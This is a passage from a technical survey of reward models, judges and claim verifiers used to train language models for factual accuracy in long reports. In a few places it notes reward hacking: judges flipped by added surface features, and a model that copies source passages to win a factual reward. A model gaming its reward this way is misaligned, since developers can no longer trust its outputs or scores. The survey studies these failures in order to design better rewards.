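Planted errors seem to be easier to catch than natural ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a factuality test built from 475 real user requests, in which the judge has to pick the one accurate answer out of four. The team collected ordinary answers from nine models and also told models to write answers with subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labeled each answer as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models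 disagreed.

Reward models did worse on the test when all the inaccurate answers came from ordinary responses than when some or all contained errors that a model had been told to insert. A model usually has to have learned the correct fact to insert an error on instruction, and a judge with similar training has probably learned it too. When a model makes a natural error, it may have learned something false, and the judge may have learned the same thing. The final test mixes both kinds because there weren't enough natural errors, so its scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be with natural errors alone.

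Two language models produced the labels, and the team spot-checked them, so an answer could still count as accurate if it contained an error that neither model detected. Discarding cases where the models disagreed removes some bad labels, but it also removes many of the cases where a fact was hard to judge.

A judge that guesses would get 25% on this test. LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B, a model specialised for judging, got the highest score in the paper, 87.2%. Claude Opus 4 got 82.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 67.4%. So the better judges of 2025 caught most errors of this kind, but the answers were generally much shorter than a research report.

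Choosing a reward model by its overall score can mean picking one that is worse at spotting false statements. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two sets of preference data, Skywork and Tulu. The best Skywork model had a higher average across the benchmark's six parts than the best Tulu model (70.5 against 69.4), but a much lower score on factuality (62.5 against 75.4).

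Reward models that score higher on a benchmark don't reliably train better language models, either. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train one language model with PPO and measured its average score on nine general tests. Nine of the reward models scored between about 50 and 69 on the benchmark, yet training with each gave nearly the same average, between 59.5 and 60.7. Three others scored higher on the benchmark, at 69 to 73, but training with them gave averages of only 54.5 to 56.4, barely above the 54.1 the language model scored before training. Those three had started from a different base model than the one being trained, which the team identifies as a major cause of the poor results. None of the nine tests measured the factual accuracy of long reports.

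### Judging whole research reports

DeepResearch RewardBench is closer to how developers use tournament rewards. It has 331 sets of reports: 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. The reports in a set answer the same request and differ in length by at most 10%, so a judge can't do well just by choosing the longest. Liu and colleagues also removed sets with large differences in quality. They tested 19 judges, including language models that read the reports side by side and trained reward models that score each report separately.

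The table shows how often five of these judges picked the best report or got the whole order right, in percent.

| Judge | Pair | Best of three | Order of three | Best of four | Order of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9 | 60.1 | 47.1 | 57.6 | 33.3 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 87.5 | 79.7 | 61.6 | 66.7 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9 | 91.3 | 70.3 | 81.3 | 31.3 |
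| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 81.3 | 84.8 | 66.7 | 78.8 | 60.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (trained reward model) | 68.1 | 66.7 | 47.8 | 66.7 | 30.3 |

GPT-4.1 did best on pairs, but it may have had an advantage because it helped score some of the reports early in the labeling. On sets of three, it did much worse than the other language models in the table. The best trained reward model got 68.1% of pairs right, well behind all four language models.

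Ordering four reports was much harder, partly because a judge has to place three neighbouring pairs correctly. A judge that gets each pair right 82% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all three right in about 55% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash managed 31%. The neighbours in a set of four are also closer in quality, because the limit on the difference in scores applies to the whole set. With only 33 sets, each is worth three percentage points, so the differences between judges in the last column are rough. Still, rewards that depend on the full order of a group will often contain ordering mistakes.

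Even the high pair accuracies don't show that the judges checked any facts, because the labels don't measure factual accuracy. For requests from Deep Research Bench, the labels are based on Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. For requests from a second benchmark, ResearcherBench, they are based on o3-mini's judgment of how many points on an expert's list each report covered. The PhD-level annotators then removed cases where they completely disagreed with the models. A report could do well on all these measures and still contain many false claims. The ResearcherBench labels can reflect one of the four faults, missing content, but only if the expert's list includes that content.

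Liu and colleagues examined 52 cases in which at least two of three language-model judges chose wrongly. In 33 of them, the judges used criteria that were not in the rubric. Four cases involved missing knowledge, four involved overlooked problems with citations, and in another four the judges mistook length or formatting for quality.

One of the 33 concerned ways to train small language models. One report explained why copying a larger model works better than reinforcement learning. It covered more of the expert's points and got the higher label, but its references were mostly repeated links to one paper, plus a blog post. All three judges preferred the other report, which had 32 distinct references and concrete test results. Their choice counted as a mistake, though a reader who cares about evidence might agree with it. The labels don't record which report's claims had better support, so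 they can't show whether that reader would be right.

Two model judges penalised a true claim that they lacked the knowledge to check. Two reports on Chinese films correctly gave the box-office takings of *Nezha 2* as 154.46 yi yuan. A yi is 100 million, so the film took about 15.4 billion yuan, or $2.1 billion. The judges, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, misread the figure as 154 billion yuan and called it fabricated in one report, but did not object to it in the other. A judge with a search tool could have looked up the takings.

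A third case resembles the invented statistic in the migraine example. One report on neural networks had 40 real references. The other had none, but it mentioned a power reduction of 60.82% and a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*. Gemini 2.5 Flash's assessment noted that the citations might not be real but still credited the second report for being specific. Whether or not the figure is correct, the judge rewarded precision without requiring a source. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers made a similar mistake when they trusted assertive writing.

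The proportions are uncertain because there were only four cases of each kind. Liu and colleagues also had a language model classify all the wrong judgments by the three judges, and it attributed 12.1% to missing knowledge and 8.8% to citation problems. A judgment counted as wrong only if it disagreed with the label, so the analysis left out cases where a judge and the label both favoured a report with a false claim. The study therefore can't show how often judges overlook false claims.

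*LFQA-E* provides better evidence on this question because its annotators focused on factuality and completeness. Fan and colleagues gave the model judges the same reference answer that the annotators had used. GPT-5 matched the annotators' labels 62.5% of the time and o1-mini 60.9%, compared with 79.9% for people and 47.7% for a simple rule based on answer length. Fan and colleagues found that most of the mistakes by o1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 came from failing to pick out the key points or failing to penalise irrelevant or incorrect information.

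Some of the gap comes from ties, which the model judges rarely declared. When people had called an English comparison a tie, GPT-4o agreed only 9.2% of the time, the highest rate among the seven models tested. In an older set of expert comparisons with no tie option, GPT-4o agreed with the experts 70.0% of the time and GPT-5 68.9%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge on the English comparisons with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy from 60.6% to 68.6%. People reached 83.3% on the same part of the benchmark. Because the training used the benchmark's own questions, the gain may be smaller on new ones.

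### Comparing or scoring

Judges usually do better when they see the answers together. Liu and colleagues found that language models were less accurate when they scored reports one at a time, by an average of 24.8 percentage points on pairs and 28.4 on sets of four. The scores again bunched together, mostly at 80 and 85, so reports of clearly different quality often tied. In tests by Huang, He and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the best answer 60.9% of the time when it saw all the candidates, but gave that answer the highest score only 41.1% of the time when it scored them separately. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 73.6% and 40.8%. Claude Opus 4 did better with separate scores in three of the five categories, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. It reports 58.9% overall for separate scoring, while the five category results average about 73%.

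Part of this gap depends on how a benchmark counts ties. *Long-form RewardBench* counts a tie between the best answer and a worse one as a failure, while Malik and colleagues give half a point for a two-way tie. If a judge ties on 30% of pairs and gets 80% of the rest right, its accuracy is 56% under the strict rule and 71% with half points.

A tie is also less harmful in training than a wrong choice, because it favours neither answer. A model will learn slowly from a judge that often declares ties, but such a judge may still do less damage than one that always chooses and is often wrong.

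Model judges can be easier to mislead when they compare answers than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that adding features a model judge favors, without making the answer better, flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of absolute scores. A model in training could learn to add such features and win comparisons with worse answers.

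These results are compatible with the evidence in favour of comparison. Suppose a judge privately rates an accurate answer 81 out of 100 and an inaccurate one 80. In a direct comparison, it picks the accurate answer. If adding confident wording to the inaccurate answer raises that rating by 1.5 points, the judge picks the inaccurate answer instead. But if the judge has to score each answer separately and rounds to the nearest five, both get 80 before and after the change. The added wording doesn't affect the scores, but the scores also don't show that one answer was better. Some of the stability that Tripathi and colleagues found in absolute scores may be this kind of insensitivity.

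When a judge compares answers, the order in which it reads them also affects its choice. In Liu and colleagues' tests, shuffling the reports changed accuracy by up to 7 percentage points. Developers can reduce this effect by judging each pair in both orders, as ArenaRL does. Swapping the order doesn't correct a bias toward confident writing or precise figures, because that bias favors the same answer in both orders.

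## Can feedback be attached to the claim that is wrong?

Training can penalize one wrong claim without penalizing the rest of the answer, if a person or program has identified that claim. In several experiments, this worked better than giving the whole answer a single reward. Finding the wrong claim is the hard part, because even strong models often can't tell where a long piece of work went wrong.

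### One reward per answer or one per sentence

Credit assignment means deciding which parts of an answer deserve the reward or the blame. Basic GRPO skips this decision: every token $t$ in rollout $i$ gets the rollout's own advantage, so $A_{i,t} = A_i$. Suppose that a verifier also gives each sentence a score $s$, which is −1 if the sentence contains a false claim and 0 otherwise. Adding this score after the group normalization, so that a shared penalty doesn't cancel, gives

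$$A_{i,t} = A_i + w \cdot s_{i,j(t)}$$

where $j(t)$ is the sentence that contains token $t$ and $w$ sets the size of the penalty.

In the migraine example, all four reports gave the wrong approval year, and the advantages on that year were 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, which sum to zero. A penalty of $w = 0.5$ lowers them to 0.84, −0.05, −0.95 and −1.84, which sum to −2, so training makes the wrong year less likely. The advantages on true sentences don't change. The advantage on the invented statistic in the winning report also drops from 1.34 to 0.84, but it is positive, so training still reinforces the statistic. The penalty would have to exceed 1.34 to discourage it.

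Even a penalty applied only to the wrong year doesn't supply the right one. When one token becomes less likely, the alternatives gain roughly in proportion to the probability they already had, so the model may switch to a different wrong year. The penalty is also weakest on the errors the model makes most consistently. It lowers a token's raw score by an amount proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so the reduction for a year with a probability of 99% is one-fiftieth of that for a year at 50%.

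### Fine-Grained RLHF

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) developed this kind of training for long answers in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, uses PPO and gives token $t$ the reward

$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t)}$$

Here $k$ runs over kinds of fault and $j$ over the segments of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $R_k$ is the reward model for fault $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at $T_j^k$, the last token of the segment, and 0 elsewhere, so each reward arrives when its segment ends. The last term penalizes divergence from the initial model. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model gives a single reward at the final token of the answer.

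PPO computes a token's advantage from the rewards that arrive at or after it, minus what its second network predicted. A penalty for a wrong date in the third sentence therefore doesn't lower the advantages of tokens in the fourth. But if the same wrong date appears in every answer, the second network can learn to predict the penalty, and subtracting that prediction cancels the penalty, much as subtracting the group mean does in GRPO.

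The team built the QA-Feedback dataset from ambiguous factual questions. Each question came with passages to answer from, so the model didn't have to search. Crowdworkers marked three kinds of fault in the model's answers, and the team trained a reward model for each kind.

| Fault | Segment | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
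| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | Any number | 0.3 |

The segments reflect what workers could agree on. When two workers marked the same answer, they rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Missing information has no location in the text, so the score for it still applies to the whole answer, and the reward model for that score learned from comparisons between answers.

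For comparison, the same workers judged four answers per question in pairs, considering every error they could find but not marking any. Each task took about six minutes per question. The team then trained the same model, T5-large, with each kind of feedback.

The factual reward model found no error in 74.9% of sentences before reinforcement learning, 78.1% after preference training and 81.6% after Fine-Grained RLHF. The last figure is probably too high, because the same reward model supplied the training rewards. But people who checked answers to 200 test questions also found fewer factual errors after Fine-Grained RLHF than after preference training. They judged the Fine-Grained RLHF answers more complete in 39 cases and less complete in 19. Fine-Grained RLHF won 61 comparisons of overall quality and lost 49, a difference that could easily be chance.

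Preference training also reduced factual errors, which supports the argument that many comparisons can teach a model to be more accurate in general. But the conditions were favorable, because the reference answers averaged only 65 words and the workers had the relevant passages in front of them. Even so, the preference reward model predicted the workers' choices correctly in only 57.2% of pairs. The completeness model was correct on 70.9% of pairs, and the factual model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly.

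This experiment changed the kind of feedback as well as its location, so it can't show how much the location contributed. The team's other experiment, on toxic language, isolates the location better. An existing classifier gives any text a toxicity score $P$. One version of the training used $1 - P(y)$ as a single reward at the end. The other rewarded each sentence by how much it changed the score, and those rewards add up to

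$$\sum_j \big[P(y_1 \ldots y_{j-1}) - P(y_1 \ldots y_j)\big] = P(\text{empty text}) - P(y)$$

The sentence rewards add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from a constant, and differ only in when they are given. Measured toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence rewards and to 0.130 with the single reward. This is good evidence that placing feedback where the fault occurs helps by itself, at least in texts of up to 48 tokens.

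The separate rewards also competed. Without the relevance reward, average length rose from about 102 to 179 because the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factual reward, the share of sentences with no detected factual error dropped to 64.0%, below the 73.5% before reinforcement learning. The factual reward model often misjudged sentences that heavily rephrased a passage, so copying was also a safe way to get a high factual reward.

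### Training on sentence labels

A research report may contain hundreds of sentences, and paying people to mark them all is expensive. In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) replaced the annotators with an automatic checker. They also replaced PPO with a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO resembles DPO but needs only a good or bad label for each answer, with no pairs. A single sentence can therefore have its own label, even though no other answer contains a matching sentence to compare it with. The method works as follows:

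1. The model writes long answers to questions about specific people, places, events and other subjects.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo splits each sentence into claims and checks them against passages from Wikipedia.
3. A sentence gets a good label only if the passages support all its claims.
4. Training makes good sentences more likely and bad ones less likely, given the prompt and the sentences before them.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats for three rounds in total.

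For a sentence $s$ that follows text $c$, let $u = \log \frac{\pi(s \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid c)}$, which measures how much more likely the sentence has become than under the reference model. Leaving out the constants that weight good and bad examples, the loss for that sentence is

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(u - z)\big) & \text{if the sentence is good} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z - u)\big) & \text{if the sentence is bad} \end{cases}$$

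where $z$ is the model's average drift from the reference. The formula has no group mean of rewards. If every answer contains the same wrong date, the checker can label that sentence bad every time, and each label makes it less likely.

FactAlign gives this loss a weight of 2 and adds it to an ordinary KTO loss for whole answers. An answer counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75. F1@100 combines factual precision with how close the answer comes to 100 claims.

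Huang and Chen tested the sentence loss by removing it from one round of training on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Factual precision started at 77.4%, rose to 78.4% with the sentence loss, and fell to 73.3% without it. F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 77.1 with the sentence loss and to 73.1 without it. So training on whole-answer labels alone improved the combined score but made the average claim less reliable, and adding sentence labels prevented that loss of reliability. They also found that the sentence loss occasionally made training unstable.

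After all three rounds, F1@100 was 86.5, mostly because the answers had become longer. The average number of claims doubled from 67 to 135, while precision rose only to 79.6%. These averages imply roughly 15 unsupported claims per answer before training and 28 after. Precision rose more for Llama 3 8B, from 71.9% to 78.5%, with a much smaller increase in the number of claims.

The result also depended on mixing in general preference data. Without it, F1@100 fell to 61.3 and the model often repeated itself. This is a problem for anyone who retrains FactAlign without that data, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) did.

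*Mask-DPO* (2025) keeps DPO's pairs but excludes from the loss any false sentences in the preferred answer and any true sentences in the rejected answer.

| Sentence | In the preferred answer | In the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | Becomes more likely | No direct effect |
| False | No direct effect | Becomes less likely |

A wrong date that appears in both answers therefore becomes less likely overall, because only the copy in the rejected answer counts. In ordinary DPO, the two copies would largely cancel out. The method also doesn't penalize true claims in the rejected answer. But it doesn't penalize false claims that appear only in preferred answers either, so it stops reinforcing the invented migraine statistic without discouraging it.

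The paper reports that factuality improved both inside and outside the training domain, and that the variety of topics mattered more than the number of questions. It suggests this is because correcting one topic also affects nearby topics in the model's internal knowledge. If so, developers wouldn't have to correct every fact individually. But similar results could also occur if the model had learned to be more cautious in general.

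### When the source is wrong

Fine-Grained RLHF and FactAlign both check claims against supplied or retrieved text, which may itself be wrong or misleading. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) address this in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*. They call a sentence faithful if it matches the supporting documents and correct if it is actually true. Their example is an answer which states that George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949, based on a document that gives 1949 as the year of publication. He wrote it in 1948. (Strictly, the document doesn't support the answer either, since it only mentions publication.)

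The team took questions from Tencent's search engine and had annotators label each sentence of the answers for faithfulness. A second annotator then judged whether the sentence was true, searching the web where necessary, and wrote a short reason. The reward model learned to produce the faithfulness label first, then the reasoning, then the correctness label. The reasoning step lets it use its own knowledge when a document looks unreliable.

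The team used F1 to measure how well different reward models found incorrect sentences. F1 here combines the share of flagged sentences that were incorrect with the share of incorrect sentences that were flagged.

| Reward model | F1 for incorrect sentences |
|---|---|
| Trained on whole-answer scores | 0.256 |
| Trained on sentence correctness | 0.319 |
| Faithfulness, reasoning, correctness | 0.338 |
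| The same, after reinforcement learning | 0.345 |

Most of the improvement came from using sentence labels at all. The first model was unlikely to do well on this test because the team had to give every sentence in an answer the same score. The best F1, 0.345, is still poor. If that model misses errors and raises false alarms equally often, about two-thirds of the sentences it flags as wrong are actually correct, and it misses about two-thirds of the incorrect ones.

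Part of the difficulty is that errors were rare, with about 87% of answers in the dataset labeled correct. When Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the model only for labeling sentences accurately, it got worse at finding false ones, probably because the label "correct" was usually right. Adding a reward for catching incorrect sentences fixed this.

This reward model, combined with a second model that rewarded usefulness, improved the correctness of answers by up to 30.3% and their usefulness by up to 35% across several test sets. These results suggest that sentence feedback can help on average even when many penalties fall on the wrong sentence.

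### Rewarding a correction

A penalty tells the model what not to write. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, instead reward the model for repairing a suspect claim. To find such claims cheaply, they use probes: small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The steps are:

1. One probe finds the spans that contain factual claims.
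2. A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false or unsupported.
3. If the probability is high, the model considers the claim in a separate context and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. A third or fourth probe scores the retraction or correction. The reward multiplies this score by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic.

Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the claims used to train the probes, checking them with web search. Once trained, the probes cost about 90 times less per rewarded repair than Gemini. During the model's training, the probes used activations from the original Gemma 3 12B rather than from the version being trained.

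This arrangement makes credit assignment much easier, because each repair is a short text about one claim. It could also help when every report makes the same error. For example, if all the reports give the wrong year, several attempts to correct it may give different years, and a good reward can then favor the right one.

The complete system reduced the rate of hallucinated claims by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer errors in its initial text, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. The other 35 came from inserting repairs into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the later text more accurate. Most of the benefit therefore requires running the probes and writing repairs every time the model answers. Reaching 58% also required choosing the best of 32 attempted repairs.

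The probes' main limitation may be that they miss errors the model is confident about. Prasad and colleagues interpret a probe's output as the model's uncertainty about a claim. If the model has firmly learned the false claim that regulators approved a drug in 2021, its activations may show little sign of the error. But the probes learned from outside labels, so they might still catch some of these errors.

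### Finer credit from rankings

ArenaFlow, the successor to ArenaRL, tries to get more detailed feedback from the tournament itself. Zhang, Ding and colleagues apply it to whole trajectories, meaning the sequence of reasoning steps and searches that ends in a final answer. The rank reaches the individual steps in four stages:

1. Sixteen trajectories play ArenaRL's seeded knockout, and their final ranks give each one an advantage $A_i$.
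2. In every match, the judge names the winner and lists the steps that decided the win.
3. The program adds up the mentions of each step. A mention in a later round counts more, because the trajectory was beating stronger opponents.
4. It divides each total by the highest total in that trajectory, which gives step $k$ a credit $g_i^k$ between 0 and 1.

The advantage for the step is then

$$A_i^k = A_i + \max(A_i, 0) \cdot g_i^k$$

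In a group of 16, the top trajectory has an advantage of about 1.63. Its most credited step gets 3.25, and a step the judge never mentioned gets 1.63. In a trajectory with a negative advantage, the second term is zero, so all steps get the same penalty. ArenaFlow therefore gives extra credit to steps that helped a trajectory win, but never gives an extra penalty to a step that contained a mistake. If a step in a winning trajectory relied on a false statistic, it keeps its positive advantage, and gets extra credit if the judge thought the statistic was decisive.

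The steps are also too large to isolate a claim. In the paper's example trajectory, the final report is a single step, so all its claims share one advantage. One of them, that a coal mine cut its accident rate by 65%, has no citation that a reader could follow.

The process includes a limited factual check. On research tasks, the judge rates whether key facts have enough support and contain no obvious errors, but its instructions limit it to documents retrieved in the trajectory. It can notice a claim that those documents don't support, but not a false claim that they do support. Accuracy is one of four criteria for the answer, and the answer makes up half of the total score, so accuracy counts for one-eighth of the total.

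On the travel-planning benchmark, ArenaFlow scored 55.4 with the step credit and 48.6 without it. Removing its other new part, a memory of strategies from earlier winners, lowered the score further, to 41.2. Three human experts marked the decisive steps in 200 comparisons, and the judge's choices matched theirs fairly well, with an F1 of 79.5%. This shows that the judge can identify what made a trajectory win, but neither result shows that it can identify a false claim.

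### Can a judge find the fault?

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models locate mistakes in logs of AI agents at work, rather than in reports. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each failed run, and six recent models then tried to find the same step.

The best result from any judge was 63.2% on science runs, which averaged 10 steps, and 26.8% on software runs, which averaged 28 steps. GPT-5.5 had the best science result and got 21.9% on software, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best software result and got 57.9% on science. The science figures are rough because they rest on only 38 failed runs.

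Length may not have caused the drop, because the tasks differed too. Rahman and colleagues state that errors in location were also largest on the longest runs within each domain, but the paper has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be. An exact match is also less likely by chance on a longer run. Picking a step at random would succeed about 10% of the time on a 10-step run and 4% on a 28-step run, so GPT-5.5's accuracy was about six times chance in both domains. If a guess within three steps counts as correct, its score on software runs rises to 48.7%. A near miss would help a person debugging the run, but a penalty based on it would fall on the wrong step.

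Training on human labels helped. The team trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier, on logs in which people had marked every step correct or incorrect, and reports that it located first mistakes better than the much larger judges. As with the reward model for Tencent's questions, the training reward had to discourage marking everything correct. For failed runs, the team multiplied the share of correct steps that Scout marked correct by the share of incorrect steps it marked incorrect, so missing every mistake scored zero on that part of the reward.

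Single claims in a report may be easier to check than steps in a log. A verifier can look up whether a drug was approved in 2019 without relying on the surrounding sentences or working out which mistake came first. But a false sentence in a report can also result from a much earlier mistake. In the software runs, 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of those that followed a correct one. If a system misreads a table at step 3 and repeats the figure in its report at step 30, penalizing the sentence makes that figure less likely but does little to teach the model to read the table properly.

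## How are claims checked, and how reliable is the check as a reward?

Most verifiers split an answer into claims, look for evidence on each one, and have a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. They make enough mistakes that a single answer's score is only a rough guide to its accuracy. Random mistakes mostly slow training, but consistent ones do more damage because a model can learn to write the kind of false claim that its verifier accepts.

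### One paragraph through the pipeline

Suppose that a report on street lamps contains this invented paragraph:

> Eastmere replaced its 4,200 street lamps with LEDs in 2019, which cut the town's lighting bill by 48%. The new light is a welcome change. If electricity prices stay high, the lamps will pay for themselves by 2030.

A verifier would handle it roughly as follows:

1. Split the text into claims. The first sentence makes three: that Eastmere switched to LEDs, that it had 4,200 lamps, and that it switched in 2019.
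2. Make each claim understandable on its own. "It cut the town's lighting bill by 48%" becomes "Switching to LED street lamps cut Eastmere's lighting bill by 48%".
3. Drop what nobody can check, here the breath of fresh air.
4. Retrieve evidence. A web search for each claim finds the town's audit.
5. Give a verdict on each claim.
6. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of claims checked.

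| Claim | Evidence in the audit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Eastmere switched its street lamps to LEDs | Confirms it | Supported |
| It had 4,200 street lamps | Confirms it | Supported |
| It switched in 2019 | Gives 2022 | Contradicted |
| The switch cut its lighting bill by 48% | Confirms it | Supported |
| The lamps will pay for themselves by 2030 if electricity prices stay high | None | Inconclusive |

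Factual precision is 3/5, or 60%. If the verifier had counted "breath of fresh air" as a claim and found no support for it, precision would be 50%. If it had treated the first sentence as a single claim, the wrong year would have made the whole sentence count as wrong, and precision would be 1/3, or 33%. These scores differ even though the text and evidence are the same, so scores from different verifiers aren't comparable.

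The second step can change what a claim means. Without its condition about electricity prices, the last claim is a much stronger prediction. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *VERIFACT* that 12.68% of the facts extracted by SAFE, a widely used verifier, were incomplete, about half of them because a condition was missing.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checked biographies written by language models against Wikipedia. It scored each fact separately because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

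Human checkers measured ChatGPT's factual precision at 58.3%, at a cost of $4 per answer. The researchers then automated the check by retrieving passages and using a language model to judge the claims. For each of the three systems they tested, the best automatic version came within two percentage points of the human score.

That is good enough for comparing systems, but it is weak evidence that individual verdicts are correct, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out in an average. Judging every fact by coin toss would have come within nine points of the overall score for both ChatGPT and the older InstructGPT. As a verifier, ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller model based on LLaMA. But its overall scores for those two systems were further off than those of the best LLaMA version, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts and so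 didn't cancel out.

The bias also depended on which system had written the text. One LLaMA version overestimated ChatGPT's precision by 17 points but was almost exactly right for Perplexity, a system that searches the web. A verifier that is well calibrated at the start of training might therefore become less so as the model's writing changes.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024 and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It also added steps to rewrite vague references and remove irrelevant claims. Its score, F1@K, is the general form of the F1@100 used for FactAlign. *HalluLens* (2025) describes $K$ as reflecting the answer length that people prefer.

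Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that SAFE still extracted almost everything, including opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE also split sentences into overlapping claims, so a sentence about a museum could yield separate claims that it is a place, a museum, and one of the best museums of its kind. A few easy facts can then count several times.

VeriScore extracts only checkable claims, each describing one event or state with its details, and uses the neighbouring sentences to work out what words like "it" refer to. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google search query and judges the claim from the titles and short snippets of up to ten results.

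VeriScore has only two verdicts, supported and unsupported, and most unsupported claims are not known to be false. When annotators judged 320 claims against search results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. A reward based on these verdicts therefore mostly penalizes claims that a few search snippets neither supported nor contradicted.

VeriScore was still in use in 2026, run with newer models. The main measure of factuality in *Only Say What You Know* (2026) is VeriScore run with GPT-5, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster version with Llama 3.3 70B to supply training rewards. Some newer verifiers drop the fixed sequence of steps. *EAVer* (2026) uses one agent, which works through the whole answer and decides as it goes what to search for and which claims the results settle.

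### Missing evidence or misread evidence

A verifier can reach a wrong verdict because it lacks the evidence or because it misreads the evidence it has. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes for 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, which is based on Wikipedia; 93 from FEVER 2.0, which has deliberately difficult claims of the same kind; and 100 from AVeriTeC, which has real-world claims and web evidence. The paper's verifier searches a collection of texts and passes up to eight passages to a judge model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. Rules can then overturn the judge's verdict.

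The team tested the verifier on the same claims under two conditions. In the easy condition, the collections held only evidence that the datasets' annotators had marked. In the hard condition, the verifier had to search the full collections of 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and 55 million passages from archived web pages. The table covers errors on claims for which the datasets supply evidence, when the verifier searched once, using the claim itself as the query.

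| What happened to the reference evidence | Easy retrieval | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Some of it was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find all of it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but the judge did not receive all of it | 2 | 3 |
| The judge received all of it and the verdict was still wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

When the evidence was easy to find, the judge had all of it in 56 of the 62 cases it got wrong. Methods that searched more, by asking follow-up questions or planning several searches, made two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain in accuracy.

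With the full collections, most of the errors involved missing evidence. The whole increase in these errors came from AVeriTeC, as the two Wikipedia datasets had 27 such errors in both conditions. The measure for AVeriTeC also changed, from the annotators' written answers to the web pages they had cited. A page the verifier missed may not have been essential, because another page could contain the same evidence. The two columns therefore show that retrieval matters more in realistic conditions, but not exactly how much.

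The full collections caused a different problem on the Wikipedia datasets. The verifier was right on 49 of the 65 claims labeled "not enough information" in the easy condition, but on only 14 in the hard one. With plenty of related text available, it declared 48 of the 65 supported or refuted. The team did not check whether the text justified those verdicts.

Some errors came from rules meant to prevent them. In the easy condition, the verifier answered "not enough information" for 33 claims, even though the judge had the full evidence supporting or refuting them. The judge abstained on 15 of these claims, and the rules overturned its definite verdict on the other 18. One of these claims was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted this, but its verdict field read "supported", and a rule that detected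 the mismatch changed the verdict to "not enough information". Another rule, meant for quotations, was wrongly applied to a claim that revenue "goes to states" because "states" was on its list of reporting verbs.

Developers can fix faults like these once they record the verdict before and after each step. The exact proportions may differ for other verifiers, because the main experiment used one small judge and the team had already used all 293 claims while developing the system.

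### Training the verifier to find the right evidence

Developers can also train the verifier. If they reward only the verdict, a verifier that chooses among three labels can often be right by luck. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, therefore reward the evidence as well. Their models may search up to three times before they give a verdict and cite passages. If $P$ is the set of passages the model cites and $G$ the set that annotators marked, the reward is

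$$R = 2 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict is right}] \cdot w + \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|} + \mathbb{1}[\text{format is right}]$$

The weight $w$ is 1 if the model cites every passage in $G$, 0.5 if it cites more than half of them, and 0 otherwise. For claims that lack enough evidence, $w$ is always 1.

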